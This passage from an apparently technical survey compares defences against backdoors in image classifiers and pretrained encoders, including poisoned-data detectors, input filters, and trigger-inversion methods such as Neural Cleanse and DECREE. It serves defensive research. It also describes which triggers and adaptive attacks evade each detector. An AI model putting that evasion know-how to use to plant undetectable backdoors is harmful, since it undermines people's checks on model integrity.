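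CT fails for a related reason. With so few weights to change, it can't make the model forget the ordinary classes. As a result, many clean images keep a low loss and can't be distinguished from poisoned ones.

A user also can't count on the model learning poisoned examples first. Zhang and colleagues trained a head on poisoned traffic-sign data and set aside the 1,960 images with the lowest loss early in training, none of which carried the patch trigger. But when the encoder already contained a backdoor with the same trigger as the data, the lowest-loss group included 401 poisoned images.

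The next table gives their detection results, as percentages, for the CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.21% ASR and for a similar one with a blended trigger. BadNets here means the patch trigger. CT and ASSET each had 1,000 clean images.

| Method | BadNets images found | Clean images flagged | ASR after retraining | Blended images found | Clean images flagged | ASR after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
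| No detector | – | – | 92.21 | – | – | 89.12 |
| Activation clustering | 71.92 | 5.61 | 76.02 | 0.00 | 6.86 | 82.48 |
| Spectral signatures | 49.76 | 37.19 | 59.24 | 64.48 | 36.81 | 39.21 |
| SPECTRE | 22.16 | 37.89 | 74.80 | 29.44 | 37.71 | 68.60 |
| CT | 0.00 | – | 92.21 | 0.00 | – | 89.12 |
| ASSET | 32.16 | 1.23 | 64.68 | 22.88 | 1.46 | 87.10 |

None of the methods produced a safe classifier. Activation clustering found 72% of the 1,250 BadNets images, but about 350 remained, and the ASR was still 76%. It found none of the blended-trigger images, yet the ASR fell by almost seven points, so a drop of that size is not evidence that a detector worked.

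The high false-positive rate of spectral signatures comes mostly from its deletion rule. Judging by the percentages, it deleted about 18,750 images, or 1,875 from each of the ten classes, which is 1.5 times the number of poisoned images. Even with a perfect ranking, this rule would have deleted 17,500 clean images, or 36% of them. It deleted 30% of the images in the target class, so random deletion would have caught 30% of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures caught more than that for both triggers, while SPECTRE, a later refinement, did no better than chance for either.

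The two studies disagree most about ASSET, which found 99.2% of the blended images in one and 22.88% in the other. They differ in several ways:

- Pan and colleagues poisoned 20% of all the fine-tuning data, while Zhang and colleagues poisoned 20% of one class, or 2.5% of the total. With ten equal classes and one target, the higher rate means that poisoned images outnumber the target's real images by more than two to one.
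- The encoders had different pretraining data, and one study trained a single final layer while the other trained a three-layer head.
- ASSET normally trains a full network as its detector. Zhang and colleagues adapted the methods they tested to users who can train only a head, and they blame this restriction for ASSET's failure.

The restriction is probably the most important difference. When Pan and colleagues trained from scratch, ASSET found all 25 poisoned images in a set of 50,000, so a low poisoning rate alone doesn't make it fail. But they didn't test such low rates in transfer learning, and no experiment changes only one of these factors.

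A user with clean images and enough computing power to train a separate detector may therefore get results closer to those of Pan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, ASSET took about 30 minutes on an older graphics card, plus another 30 to train the poisoned model it examines. It also worked on text, finding every poisoned example in a set of film reviews with a 10% poisoning rate and cutting the ASR to 10.3%. Activation clustering found 79.8% of the poisoned reviews and left an ASR of 68.4%.

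A high true-positive rate does not guarantee that retraining will remove the backdoor. When all the weights were fine-tuned, CT found 94.6% of the images with a patch trigger, but the retrained model still had an attack success rate of 93.2%.

### Selecting examples to trust

Zhang and colleagues' T-Core method looks for a small number of clean examples instead of every poisoned one. It needs no separate clean data. It first trains a head on all the suspect data, then records activations at the encoder's output and the first two layers of the head. For each class, it applies two rules.

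1. **Stay in the majority.** At each of the three points, T-Core groups the examples with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying close together without fixing the number of clusters in advance. It keeps only examples that are in the largest cluster every time.
2. **Keep the same neighbours.** For each remaining example, it finds the 50 nearest neighbours at each point and counts how many neighbours of the same class appear in all three lists. It selects the examples with the highest counts, up to 1% of the class.

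An image of a typical bird should stay close to the same bird images as it passes through the network, while an image of a truck labelled "bird" may change neighbours.

In 212 of 225 tests, every example T-Core selected was clean. The tests covered five datasets, several attacks and poisoning rates from 10% to 30% of the target class. The CIFAR-10 results are strong evidence that T-Core does better than chance. At a 20% poisoning rate, it selected 62 images from the target class, and a random choice of 62 would include about 12 poisoned ones. The evidence is weaker on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. T-Core selected six images there, and a random choice of six at the same rate would be entirely clean about a quarter of the time. Most of the failures were on images of house numbers, where neighbouring digits often appear at the edge of the picture.

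T-Core next enlarges this trusted set with a reversed form of confusion training. Low-loss images are a mixture of clean and poisoned, but Zhang and colleagues found that the highest-loss images were almost all clean, so the method adds those. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 images chosen this way included at most two poisoned ones, while 25,000 included as many as 387.

T-Core also uses the trusted images to clean the encoder. It damages the encoder's normalisation settings until the classifier performs badly, then learns which channels best restore accuracy on the trusted images. It resets the least useful 10% of channels and retrains them along with a new head. As this model improves, T-Core adds more images that appear clean, stopping at 90% of the dataset.

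For the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, T-Core cut the ASR from 89.12% to 5.90% and raised clean accuracy from 84.84% to 87.35%. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because T-Core retrains part of the encoder, while the undefended model's encoder isn't retrained. The ASR was below 10% for encoder poisoning, dataset poisoning and adaptive poisoning. T-Core took about 18 minutes and used 5.3 GB of GPU memory for a ResNet-18.

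The stopping point matters a great deal. The training set included 13 images with the blended trigger at 90% of the data and 88 at 95%, where the ASR jumped to 79.38%. A user who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't see this increase.

T-Core also needs plenty of data. On STL-10, it removed a backdoor inherited from the encoder, but clean accuracy fell from 76.58% to 55.23%. The majority rule assumes that most images in each class are clean, which would not be true at the poisoning rate Pan and colleagues used. An attacker who knew the selection rules and had the encoder and data could partly or fully defeat the method, with an ASR ranging from 5.65% for the faintest trigger to 92.52% for the strongest.

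### Masking an input until its trigger fails

Cleaning the fine-tuning data does not remove a backdoor that came with the encoder, unless the method also repairs the encoder, as T-Core does. Another option is to check each input when it arrives. Many older input filters look at the finished classifier's predictions, and these can fail badly after head-only training. Zhang and colleagues tested two such filters on CIFAR-10 classifiers with BadEncoder backdoors. One flagged 33.60% of triggered images and 37.00% of clean ones, and the other flagged 3.76% and 4.59%, so both were slightly worse than guessing.

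Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, look at the encoder's feature vectors instead. Their filter needs only the suspect encoder and the incoming image:

1. Divide the image into 256 squares and mask them one by one in random order.
2. Run the masked copies through the encoder, stopping when three-quarters of the image is gone. Beyond that point, clean images also change abruptly.
3. Measure the average distance between the first five feature vectors and multiply it by a scaling factor.
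4. Use the result as the radius for DBSCAN. Flag the image if its feature vectors form more than one cluster.

While a trigger is active, it dominates the encoder's output, so masking other parts of the image has little effect and the first feature vectors are very close together. Once enough of the trigger is masked, the encoder responds to the rest of the image and the feature vector changes sharply.

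Suppose the first five vectors of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average. With a scaling factor of 5, the radius is 0.005, so a later jump of 0.2 starts a new cluster. In a clean image, the early vectors might be 0.02 apart, so the radius is 0.1 and the steady changes that follow stay within one cluster. The method can work for both patch and blended triggers because it detects the jump rather than a small region of unusual attention.

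Huang and colleagues tested it with triggers on 5% of the images. For LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images in words, the accuracy column gives a caption-quality score. The other figures are percentages, except for the time per image.

| Encoder and attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy before and after | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, BadEncoder | 95.78 | 17.38 | 79.11 → 65.69 | 0.031 |
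| ResNet-34, DRUPE | 82.75 | 19.18 | 74.99 → 55.95 | 0.032 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50, BadCLIP | 93.08 | 28.38 | 57.48 → 42.49 | 0.219 |
| CLIP with Vision Transformer, BadCLIP | 95.84 | 25.76 | 61.39 → 46.92 | 0.201 |
| LLaVA-1.5, BadVision | 97.00 | 23.78 | 85.30 → 68.68 | 3.225 |

The filter cut the ASR from 83–100% to 3–8%. The accuracy figures fall so far because they count every rejected clean image as an error. In the DRUPE test, the filter flagged 523 triggered images and 2,138 clean ones, so only about one in five flagged images contained a trigger. Many of the triggered images it missed were harmless, because the trigger worked in only 49% of them.

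The extra time is small for ordinary encoders on a fast graphics card, but for LLaVA-1.5 it adds about a third to the 9.9 seconds the model already needs. The scaling factor is harder to deal with. Huang and colleagues experimented to choose a factor of 5 for the ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. A larger factor reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. Anyone using another kind of encoder should therefore try several values on clean images first.

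### Rebuilding an image from its features

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the encoder's features still describe the image. If a triggered picture of a dog produces the features of a banana, an image generated from those features should not look like a dog.

The method adapts SDXL, a pretrained image generator, to take the suspect encoder's feature vectors in place of a text prompt. It trains only some of the generator's layers, using clean images. For each incoming image $x$, the encoder $f$ produces a feature vector and the generator $G$ turns it into a new picture. A second, trusted encoder $\phi$ then compares the two pictures:

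$$s(x)=\cos\bigl(\phi(x),\ \phi(G(f(x)))\bigr).$$

A low score means that the pictures differ in content, and DEFUSE flags the image. The trusted encoder in the experiments was DINOv2, a publicly available model. Comparing pixels works much less well because feature vectors omit details such as position and viewpoint, so even a good reconstruction of a dog may show it in a different pose. The AUROC figures show the difference:

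| Attack | Comparing pixels | Comparing DINOv2 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP Backdoor | 0.735 | 0.997 |
| CTRL, a faint frequency pattern | 0.605 | 0.902 |
| BadEncoder | 0.689 | 0.931 |

DeDe, which rejected most clean inputs in Jin and colleagues' tests, also rebuilds images but compares pixels. On the seven attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, DeDe had an AUPRC between 0.46 and 0.73, while DEFUSE had one between 0.81 and 0.96. Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results to their larger images, which are harder to rebuild accurately.

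Failed detectors in this test had an AUPRC of about 0.5, which suggests that about half the images carried a trigger. If so, DEFUSE's reported precision and recall imply false-positive rates of roughly 8% to 23%, similar to or somewhat better than those of BackdoorIDS. Its precision on the CLIP Backdoor attack was 92.3%, but would fall to about 11% if only 1% of inputs carried triggers and the error rates stayed the same.

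DEFUSE takes more work to set up than BackdoorIDS because the user must first adapt a generator to the encoder. Each check then takes 20 to 30 generation steps, and each step runs a network far larger than a ResNet-18. The best threshold also varies between datasets. In a test on 50 images, an attacker who optimised noise against the whole procedure lowered the AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the inputs brought it back to 0.90.

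The method also needs a trusted encoder, so it makes most sense for a user who can't easily switch to that encoder, for example because a larger system depends on the suspect encoder's features.

### An input filter does not clear the model

A filter leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it protects only the systems that run the filter. An attacker can also keep trying with different images. In the BadEncoder test, the attack success rate was still 4.53% with BackdoorIDS in place. At that rate, if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 60%.

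The number of alarms is weak evidence of whether the model has a backdoor. At the error rates in that test, 10,000 inputs would produce roughly 1,740 alarms whether ten of them carried a trigger or none did. A filter also can't detect a trigger that nobody has used yet, so a model with a backdoor can go a long time without a true alarm.

If several flagged inputs share an unusual patch or pattern, the user can test it as a candidate trigger by measuring its flip rate on fresh images.

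## Reconstructing the trigger in a classifier

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes the model behave as if the trigger were present, so it can find a trigger before anyone has used it. It needs the finished classifier's weights and some clean images, but no poisoned examples or trusted earlier version of the model.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the standard method, which many later methods modify. It relies on the trigger acting as a shortcut to the backdoor's target class. Making a clean model label every image "bird" normally takes a large change to the pixels. If a small sticker activates a backdoor that makes the model answer "bird", changing the pixels under the sticker is enough. The smallest change that works for the target class can't be larger than the trigger, so it should be noticeably smaller than the changes that other classes need.

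### How Neural Cleanse works

The user doesn't know the target class, so Neural Cleanse treats every class in turn as the suspect. For class $t$, it searches for a pattern $\Delta$ of replacement colours and a mask $m$, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. The altered image is

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The method uses gradient descent on a set $X$ of clean images to solve

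$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\bigl(t,\,f(x')\bigr)+\lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the model assigns the altered images to class $t$. In the second term, $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of replaced pixels. Without this term, the search could cover every image with an object from class $t$, such as a bird. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search to keep the mask small while the model still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to class $t$.

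This produces a candidate trigger for every class, including classes that no attacker has touched. The existence of a candidate is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, but an unusually small mask may be. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index based on the median absolute deviation. If $M$ is the median mask size over all classes, then

$$s=1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_k\bigl|\,|m_k|-M\,\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{index}_t=\frac{\bigl|\,|m_t|-M\,\bigr|}{s}.$$

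The factor 1.4826 makes $s$ comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags any class with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 98, 105, 110, 92, 101, 96, 108, 103, 99 and 31. The median is 100. The distances from it are 2, 5, 10, 8, 1, 4, 8, 3, 1 and 69. The median distance is 4.5, so $s$ is about 6.67. The last class has an index of 69/6.67, or about 10.3, and is clearly an outlier. The next-smallest mask, 92, has an index of 1.2.

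If the trigger were larger or more spread out and the last mask had a size of 95, the median and $s$ would stay the same, but the index would fall to 0.75. The backdoor might work just as well, yet its class would look ordinary. In this example, any mask of size 87 or more would go undetected.

A cut-off of 2 can also produce many false alarms. If mask sizes in clean models followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median, and about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class. In published tests, Wang, Yao and colleagues had no false alarms on their clean models, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, had none on 60 clean models. But in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Neural Cleanse raised false alarms in 28% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 models and 90% of runs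 on clean models for 40 classes of TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs.

### Results on a transfer-learned face model

One of the original tests used transfer learning to recognise 65 people in the PubFig dataset, whose 5,850 training photographs were too few to train a large network from scratch. Wang, Yao and colleagues instead retrained the last four layers of a pretrained 16-layer face network. Some of the training photographs carried the trigger, a white square covering about 1% of the image. The backdoored model had an attack success rate of 97.03% and a clean accuracy of 95.69%, compared with 98.31% without the backdoor.

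Neural Cleanse gave the target class an index above 3 and flagged no other class. The recovered pattern was in the same place as the real square, but its mask size was 171 instead of 576, because the size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. The pattern was also good enough to repair the model. After one epoch of training on correctly labeled photographs with the pattern added, the real trigger's ASR was 6.09%, compared with 93.30% after the same training on clean photographs.

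This is a single model whose backdoor came from the fine-tuning data rather than the pretrained network, so it doesn't show that Neural Cleanse can find an inherited backdoor. The method did badly on the dormant ones that Jin and colleagues tested.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also scanned two face models from an earlier attack that ties the trigger to particular neurons. Neural Cleanse flagged both target classes, but the recovered patterns were in the wrong place and had masks only 9% and 16% as large as the real triggers. In one of these models, the researchers removed 30% of the neurons in a late layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered pattern. This cut the recovered pattern's ASR to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so testing the repair with only the recovered pattern would have been misleading. Retraining with the same pattern instead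 cut the real trigger's ASR to 3.7%.

### Large triggers and several target classes

The original experiments also measured how large a trigger can be before Neural Cleanse fails to detect it. On traffic signs, the method detected white squares up to about 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. Larger squares produced masks like those of the clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for a face model with 1,283 classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, because a model that must distinguish more classes tends to have larger clean masks.

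Backdoors with many target classes can also defeat the index, because they change what counts as a normal mask size. If the last four masks in the invented example had sizes of 30, 31, 32 and 33, the smallest would still have an index of about 3.2. If a fifth mask had a size of 34, half the classes would have small masks, and every index would be below 1. In the traffic-sign model, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still recovered the right triggers, so a person inspecting all the patterns could have noticed them.

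If several triggers lead to the same class, one search finds only one of them. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign model and needed three rounds of scanning and repair to bring the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

### Searching beyond the pixels

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger changes the same pixels in the same way in every image. Some triggers instead warp the image slightly, apply a colour filter, or vary from one image to the next. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern but apply them in another representation of the image. One network, $P$, converts the image into that representation and another, $Q$, converts it back:

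$$x'=Q\bigl((1-m)\odot P(x)+m\odot\Delta\bigr).$$

The search optimises both networks along with the mask and pattern. A filter that alters every pixel might then need only a small mask in the new representation.

With this much freedom, the two networks could learn to turn any image into a bird. UNICORN therefore requires $Q$ to undo $P$ closely, limits the mask to about 10% of the representation, and keeps the altered image similar to the original. It also combines the activations that seem to carry the trigger with the remaining activations of an unrelated clean image, and the model should still predict the target class. Without this last requirement, the average ASR of the recovered triggers fell from 94.25% to 64.56%. UNICORN flags a class if its recovered trigger has an ASR above 90%.

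Wang, Mei and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and UNICORN on 20 backdoored models for each of three triggers. Neural Cleanse found 19 of the patch backdoors, 2 of the colour-filter ones and 8 of the warping ones, while UNICORN found 19, 20 and 18. Each method wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models.

BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, avoids searching class by class. It first learns a mask $v$ that divides the features $g(x)$ entering the final layer $h$ into two groups:

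$$\min_v\ \ell\bigl(h(v\odot g(x)),y\bigr)-\ell\bigl(h((1-v)\odot g(x)),y\bigr).$$

The model should give the correct answer $y$ using only the first group, and wrong answers using only the second. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the first group changes little and the second changes a lot. If the model has a backdoor, it should assign most of the altered images to the target class.

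Xu and colleagues found that the search can reduce the loss by putting nearly every feature in the first group, because nothing limits the size of $v$. On one patch backdoor, the mask values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, leaving almost nothing in the group that should contain the backdoor. BTI-DBF found 5 of 20 patch backdoors and none of 20 blended ones. Adding a penalty on mask size raised those counts to 18 and 20. The reconstructions can also be poor. In *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a patch well, but its version of a blended trigger looked very different from the real one.

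Xu and colleagues' own detector, BAN, alters the weights instead of the image. It looks for small weight changes that cause as many errors as possible on clean images, then uses a feature mask to strengthen the effect. In a clean model the errors spread across the classes, while in a backdoored one they tend to collect in the target class. BAN can identify that class, but it doesn't give the user a trigger to test.

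The table adds up their results for three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. Each row covers 60 models, and each figure is the number of models flagged.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF with size penalty | BAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended picture | 59 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warping | 34 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Trigger that varies by image | 0 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
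| Reduced colour detail | 9 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

UNICORN and BTI-DBF found many backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but they did slightly worse on simple triggers and raised more false alarms. UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models, compared with one in 20 in its own paper. BAN had the best results, but its developers ran the comparison.

### Inversion in activation space

A trigger that changes each image differently may still cause a similar change deeper in the network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, search for this common change. They give each clean image its own alteration $\delta_x$ and minimise

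$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Bigl(-\log p_t(x+\delta_x)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert a(x+\delta_x)-a(x)-\mu\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

Here $D$ is the set of clean images, $p_t$ is the model's probability for class $t$, $a$ gives the activations at a chosen layer, and $\mu$ is the average change in those activations. The first term pushes the images towards class $t$, and the second favours alterations that change the activations of every image in the same way. Different images normally need different changes in activations to reach an ordinary class, but for the backdoor's target class the changes should agree closely and $\mu$ should be unusually large. The method applies the anomaly index to the size of $\mu$ and to the spread of the changes relative to that size.

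Li and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model for each of four triggers. At the fifth layer, the index for the size of $\mu$ was 27.5 for a patch, between 7.1 and 7.5 for warping, a blended picture and a faint chessboard pattern, and 0.5 for a clean model. At the thirteenth layer, the same index was only 0.23 for the chessboard pattern. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers and raising an alarm if any index reaches 2, but this rule would have flagged their clean model, whose index for relative spread was 2.02 at the thirteenth layer. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) reports that a detector of the same kind compared favourably with other defences.

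### Removing the features natural to a class

A class can be easy to reach because of a backdoor or because its ordinary features are distinctive. Class subspace orthogonalisation, published in December 2025, is meant to remove the ordinary features from the search so that any trigger is easier to detect.

A linear classifier shows the principle. The score of class $k$ for input $y$ is $w_k^{\top}y$, and for a clean class the weights $w_k$ are a combination of that class's training examples. The detector looks for the highest score that an input of length 1 can reach:

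$$\max_y\ w_k^{\top}y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert y\rVert=1,\quad y\perp\text{every clean example of class }k.$$

Suppose the weights for "ship" have length 5 and lie entirely along natural ship features. The weights for "bird", the target class, have length 3 along natural bird features and length 2 along the trigger direction, which is at right angles to those features. Without the second condition, the highest scores are 5 for "ship" and $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$ for "bird", so "ship" looks more suspicious. With the condition, the highest scores are 0 for "ship" and 2 for "bird", so the target class looks more suspicious.

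In a deep network, the method typically uses ten clean images to learn a mask for each class that picks out the features the class relies on. It then penalises a candidate input if its features point in the same direction as those picked out by the mask. The penalty can be added to several existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MMBD. MMBD looks for an input that maximises the gap between one class's score and the next-highest, and needs clean images only when the penalty is added.

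The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for triggers meant to work on every class. The column headings give the poisoning rate. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class.

| Method | Clean models passed | Patch, 0.1% | Blended patch, 5% | Warping, 5% | Varies by image, 5% | Reduced colour detail, 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNICORN | 52 | 54 | 76 | 56 | 34 | 40 |
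| BTI-DBF | 0 | 72 | 100 | 34 | 32 | 6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 82 | 26 | 44 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse with penalty | 70 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 74 | 18 |
| MMBD | 86 | 82 | 98 | 90 | 76 | 0 |
| MMBD with penalty | 96 | 92 | 100 | 88 | 84 | 36 |

The penalty improved Neural Cleanse on every trigger here but didn't reduce its false alarms. MMBD with the penalty did best overall. With only five clean images per class, it still passed 92% of clean models and detected 96% of the patch backdoors.

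One experiment is especially relevant to transfer learning because the backdoor came from the encoder. The researchers pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 using an attack called DRUPE, then built traffic-sign classifiers on them. Adding the penalty raised MMBD's detection rate from 4% of runs to 60%, but it still missed the backdoor in two of every five runs, and the test covered few models.

### Fewer poisoned examples

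The patch backdoor in the table reached an ASR of 99.92% with only 50 poisoned images out of 50,000. Detectors are often less accurate at such low poisoning rates. UNICORN's published detection accuracy on patches was 95% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but in the 2025 comparison it was 54% at 0.1%. For BTI-DBF, accuracy fell from 100% to 72%.

These drops reflect other differences as well as the poisoning rate, because the figures at 5% come from the methods' original papers, and the models, patches and scoring rules were not all the same. The version of BTI-DBF that reached 72% also flagged every clean model, so that figure is less useful than it looks. With a much stricter threshold, BTI-DBF detected 12% of the patch backdoors and still flagged 60% of the clean models.

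Results for MMBD at two poisoning rates in the same paper are better evidence, though they cover other triggers:

| Trigger | Lower rate | MMBD, lower rate → 10% | With penalty, lower rate → 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warping | 5% | 90 → 98 | 88 → 96 |
| Varies by image | 5% | 76 → 88 | 84 → 96 |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 5% | 30 → 78 | 76 → 100 |
| Reduced colour detail | 1% | 0 → 66 | 36 → 88 |

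Detection improved in every case, likely because a model trained on more poisoned images responds more strongly to the trigger than the attack requires, and the search detects this excess.

How much a low poisoning rate reduces detection depends on the method and dataset. With 0.1% poisoning, Neural Cleanse still detected 90% of the patches on CIFAR-10 and 72% on traffic signs, where UNICORN detected 12% and BTI-DBF 18%. The original Neural Cleanse experiments used poisoning rates of 10% to 20%, so a high detection rate in them is weak evidence that the method would detect an attack that poisons much less of the data.

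### Backdoors for a single source class

Some triggers work only on one source class, for example making the classifier label trucks as birds without changing how it labels cats. Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that moves images from all the other classes into the target class. A source-specific trigger doesn't do this, so the search may return a much larger pattern and miss the real trigger.

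In practice, many of these backdoors also affect other classes. In the 2025 experiments, a patch meant for one source class also sent 54% of triggered images from other classes to the target, and Neural Cleanse detected 94% of these backdoors. A more selective version affected only 25% of the other images, and detection fell from 94% to 48% for Neural Cleanse and from 96% to 70% for MMBD with the penalty. A warping trigger affected less than 4% of images from other classes, and none of the ten detector variants found it in more than 24% of runs.

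The direct solution is to search separately for every pair of source and target classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this successfully on a digit classifier with one such backdoor. PT-RED, which also searches by pair, detected every one-source chessboard backdoor in the 2025 comparison, while Neural Cleanse detected 70%. But PT-RED found only 10% of the patches, because it assumes that a trigger adds to the pixel values rather than replacing them.

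### The cost of more classes

A classifier with $K$ classes needs $K$ searches, or $K(K-1)$ if the user searches every ordered pair of classes. Ten classes have 90 such pairs, 43 have 1,806, and 1,283 have more than 1.6 million.

On the face model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in all. If each pair of classes took as long, searching every pair would take about nine months. Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a divide-and-conquer search that would greatly reduce that time, but didn't test it in detail.

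They tested a shortcut for the ordinary search. After about ten steps, the set of classes with the smallest masks was fairly stable, so they finished the search only for the best 100 candidates and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal range. This cut the time to 1.3 hours and gave the target class almost the same index, 3.92 instead of 3.91.

More flexible searches take longer. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model. Li and colleagues' method took about two hours on a ten-class model that had taken 20 minutes to train. On a different network with 100 classes, it took about 40 hours, even with fewer clean images per class. BTI-DBF and BAN don't repeat the search for each class. On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF took 77 seconds and BAN took 56 seconds. On a 200-class set of larger photographs, BTI-DBF took 97 minutes and BAN took 19 minutes.

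In transfer learning, the number of searches depends on the number of classes in the new task, so a ten-class head on an encoder pretrained with a thousand classes needs only ten searches.

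## Reconstructing the trigger in an encoder without classes

Someone who wants to check a downloaded encoder before building on it can't use the searches in the previous section. Neural Cleanse and its successors look for a class that is unusually easy to reach, but an encoder outputs features instead of labels, so there is no list of classes to try. The attacker's target may also be something the checker would never think of.

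In 2023, Feng, Tao and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, introduced DECREE, the first method that searches the encoder itself.

### How DECREE works

An attacker who backdoors an encoder typically picks a target, such as a photograph of a truck, and trains the encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same features as that photograph. A classifier built on the encoder then labels triggered images as trucks. DECREE looks for this clustering of features.

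Feng and colleagues measured how similar an encoder's feature vectors were across 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Adding the trigger raised the average similarity between images from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

The checker doesn't have the trigger, so DECREE searches for a patch with the same effect:

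1. Take some ordinary, unlabelled images.
2. Apply one pattern $\Delta$ and one mask $m$ to all of them, as Neural Cleanse does, to turn each image $x$ into an altered image $x'$.
3. Run the altered images through the encoder $E$ and compute the average similarity over all pairs.
4. Adjust the pattern and mask by gradient descent to make the mask as small as possible while the average similarity stays above 0.99.
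5. Divide the size of the mask by the size of the image, and flag the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

For a batch of $N$ images, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ |m|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(E(x'_p),\,E(x'_q)\bigr)>0.99.$$

This always has a solution, because covering every image completely with the same picture makes the features identical in any encoder. Only the size of the patch is therefore evidence of a backdoor. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, the threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about 102 fully replaced pixels. When the real trigger was a white square of 100 pixels, the recovered patches averaged 0.037, or about 38 pixels.

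Neural Cleanse can compare each class with the others in the same model, but DECREE reconstructs only one patch per encoder, so it depends on a fixed threshold. Jin and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.1 when they reimplemented DECREE in 2026.

### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, including ResNets pretrained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and image encoders from CLIP. It flagged 330 of the backdoored encoders and 2 of the clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.998. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders in which the attacker's target, instead of a single image, was a set of captions containing the word "one". Feng and colleagues suggest that using several captions as targets left the triggered features less tightly grouped.

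These results cover only backdoors that worked very well. When the target was an image, the researchers kept only encoders that gave an ASR of at least 99% in a classifier for the attacker's chosen task. The false-positive rate of 1.8% would also matter in a large repository. If one encoder in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 5% of the encoders flagged would actually have one.

The method is robust within its intended range. When white squares covered 2.4% to 19.1% of the image, the recovered patches averaged at most 4.9%. Patches recovered for green and purple squares were closer to the threshold, at about 8%. The search worked about as well with 50 images as with 1,000, and the images didn't have to come from the encoder's pretraining data.

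DECREE is also fast. On two small ResNets it took 15 to 20 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took 5 to 10 minutes on a classifier that had first needed about an hour of training.

### Triggers that DECREE misses

DECREE assumes that a small patch can make the features of almost any image collapse to one point. A trigger spread faintly over the whole image may have no small substitute. For one such attack, CTRL, which uses a faint frequency pattern, Feng and colleagues measured a patch size of about 0.23, well above the threshold.

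Feng and colleagues got the same size for SSL-Backdoor, although its trigger is a patch. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *SSL-Cleanse*. The attack adds the trigger only to pretraining images of the target class, so adding it to other images doesn't always give them similar features. Feng and colleagues say they missed the attack because its ASR was under 10% and they were looking for strong attacks. But its ASR was 32% to 48% in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, so a user can't dismiss it as harmless.

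Feng and colleagues also doubted that whole-image triggers could work well on encoders. They adapted two from ordinary classifiers, and both had an ASR of about 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) later described BadVision, which adds faint noise to the whole image and had an ASR of nearly 100% on two large encoders, CLIP and EVA. DECREE recovered patches of 0.220 and 0.498 from the backdoored encoders, close to the sizes for the clean versions. *IPBA* (2025), whose triggers are also hard to see, likewise reports sizes above 0.1 for every backdoor it tested. The dormant backdoors that DECREE missed in Jin and colleagues' tests had whole-image triggers too.

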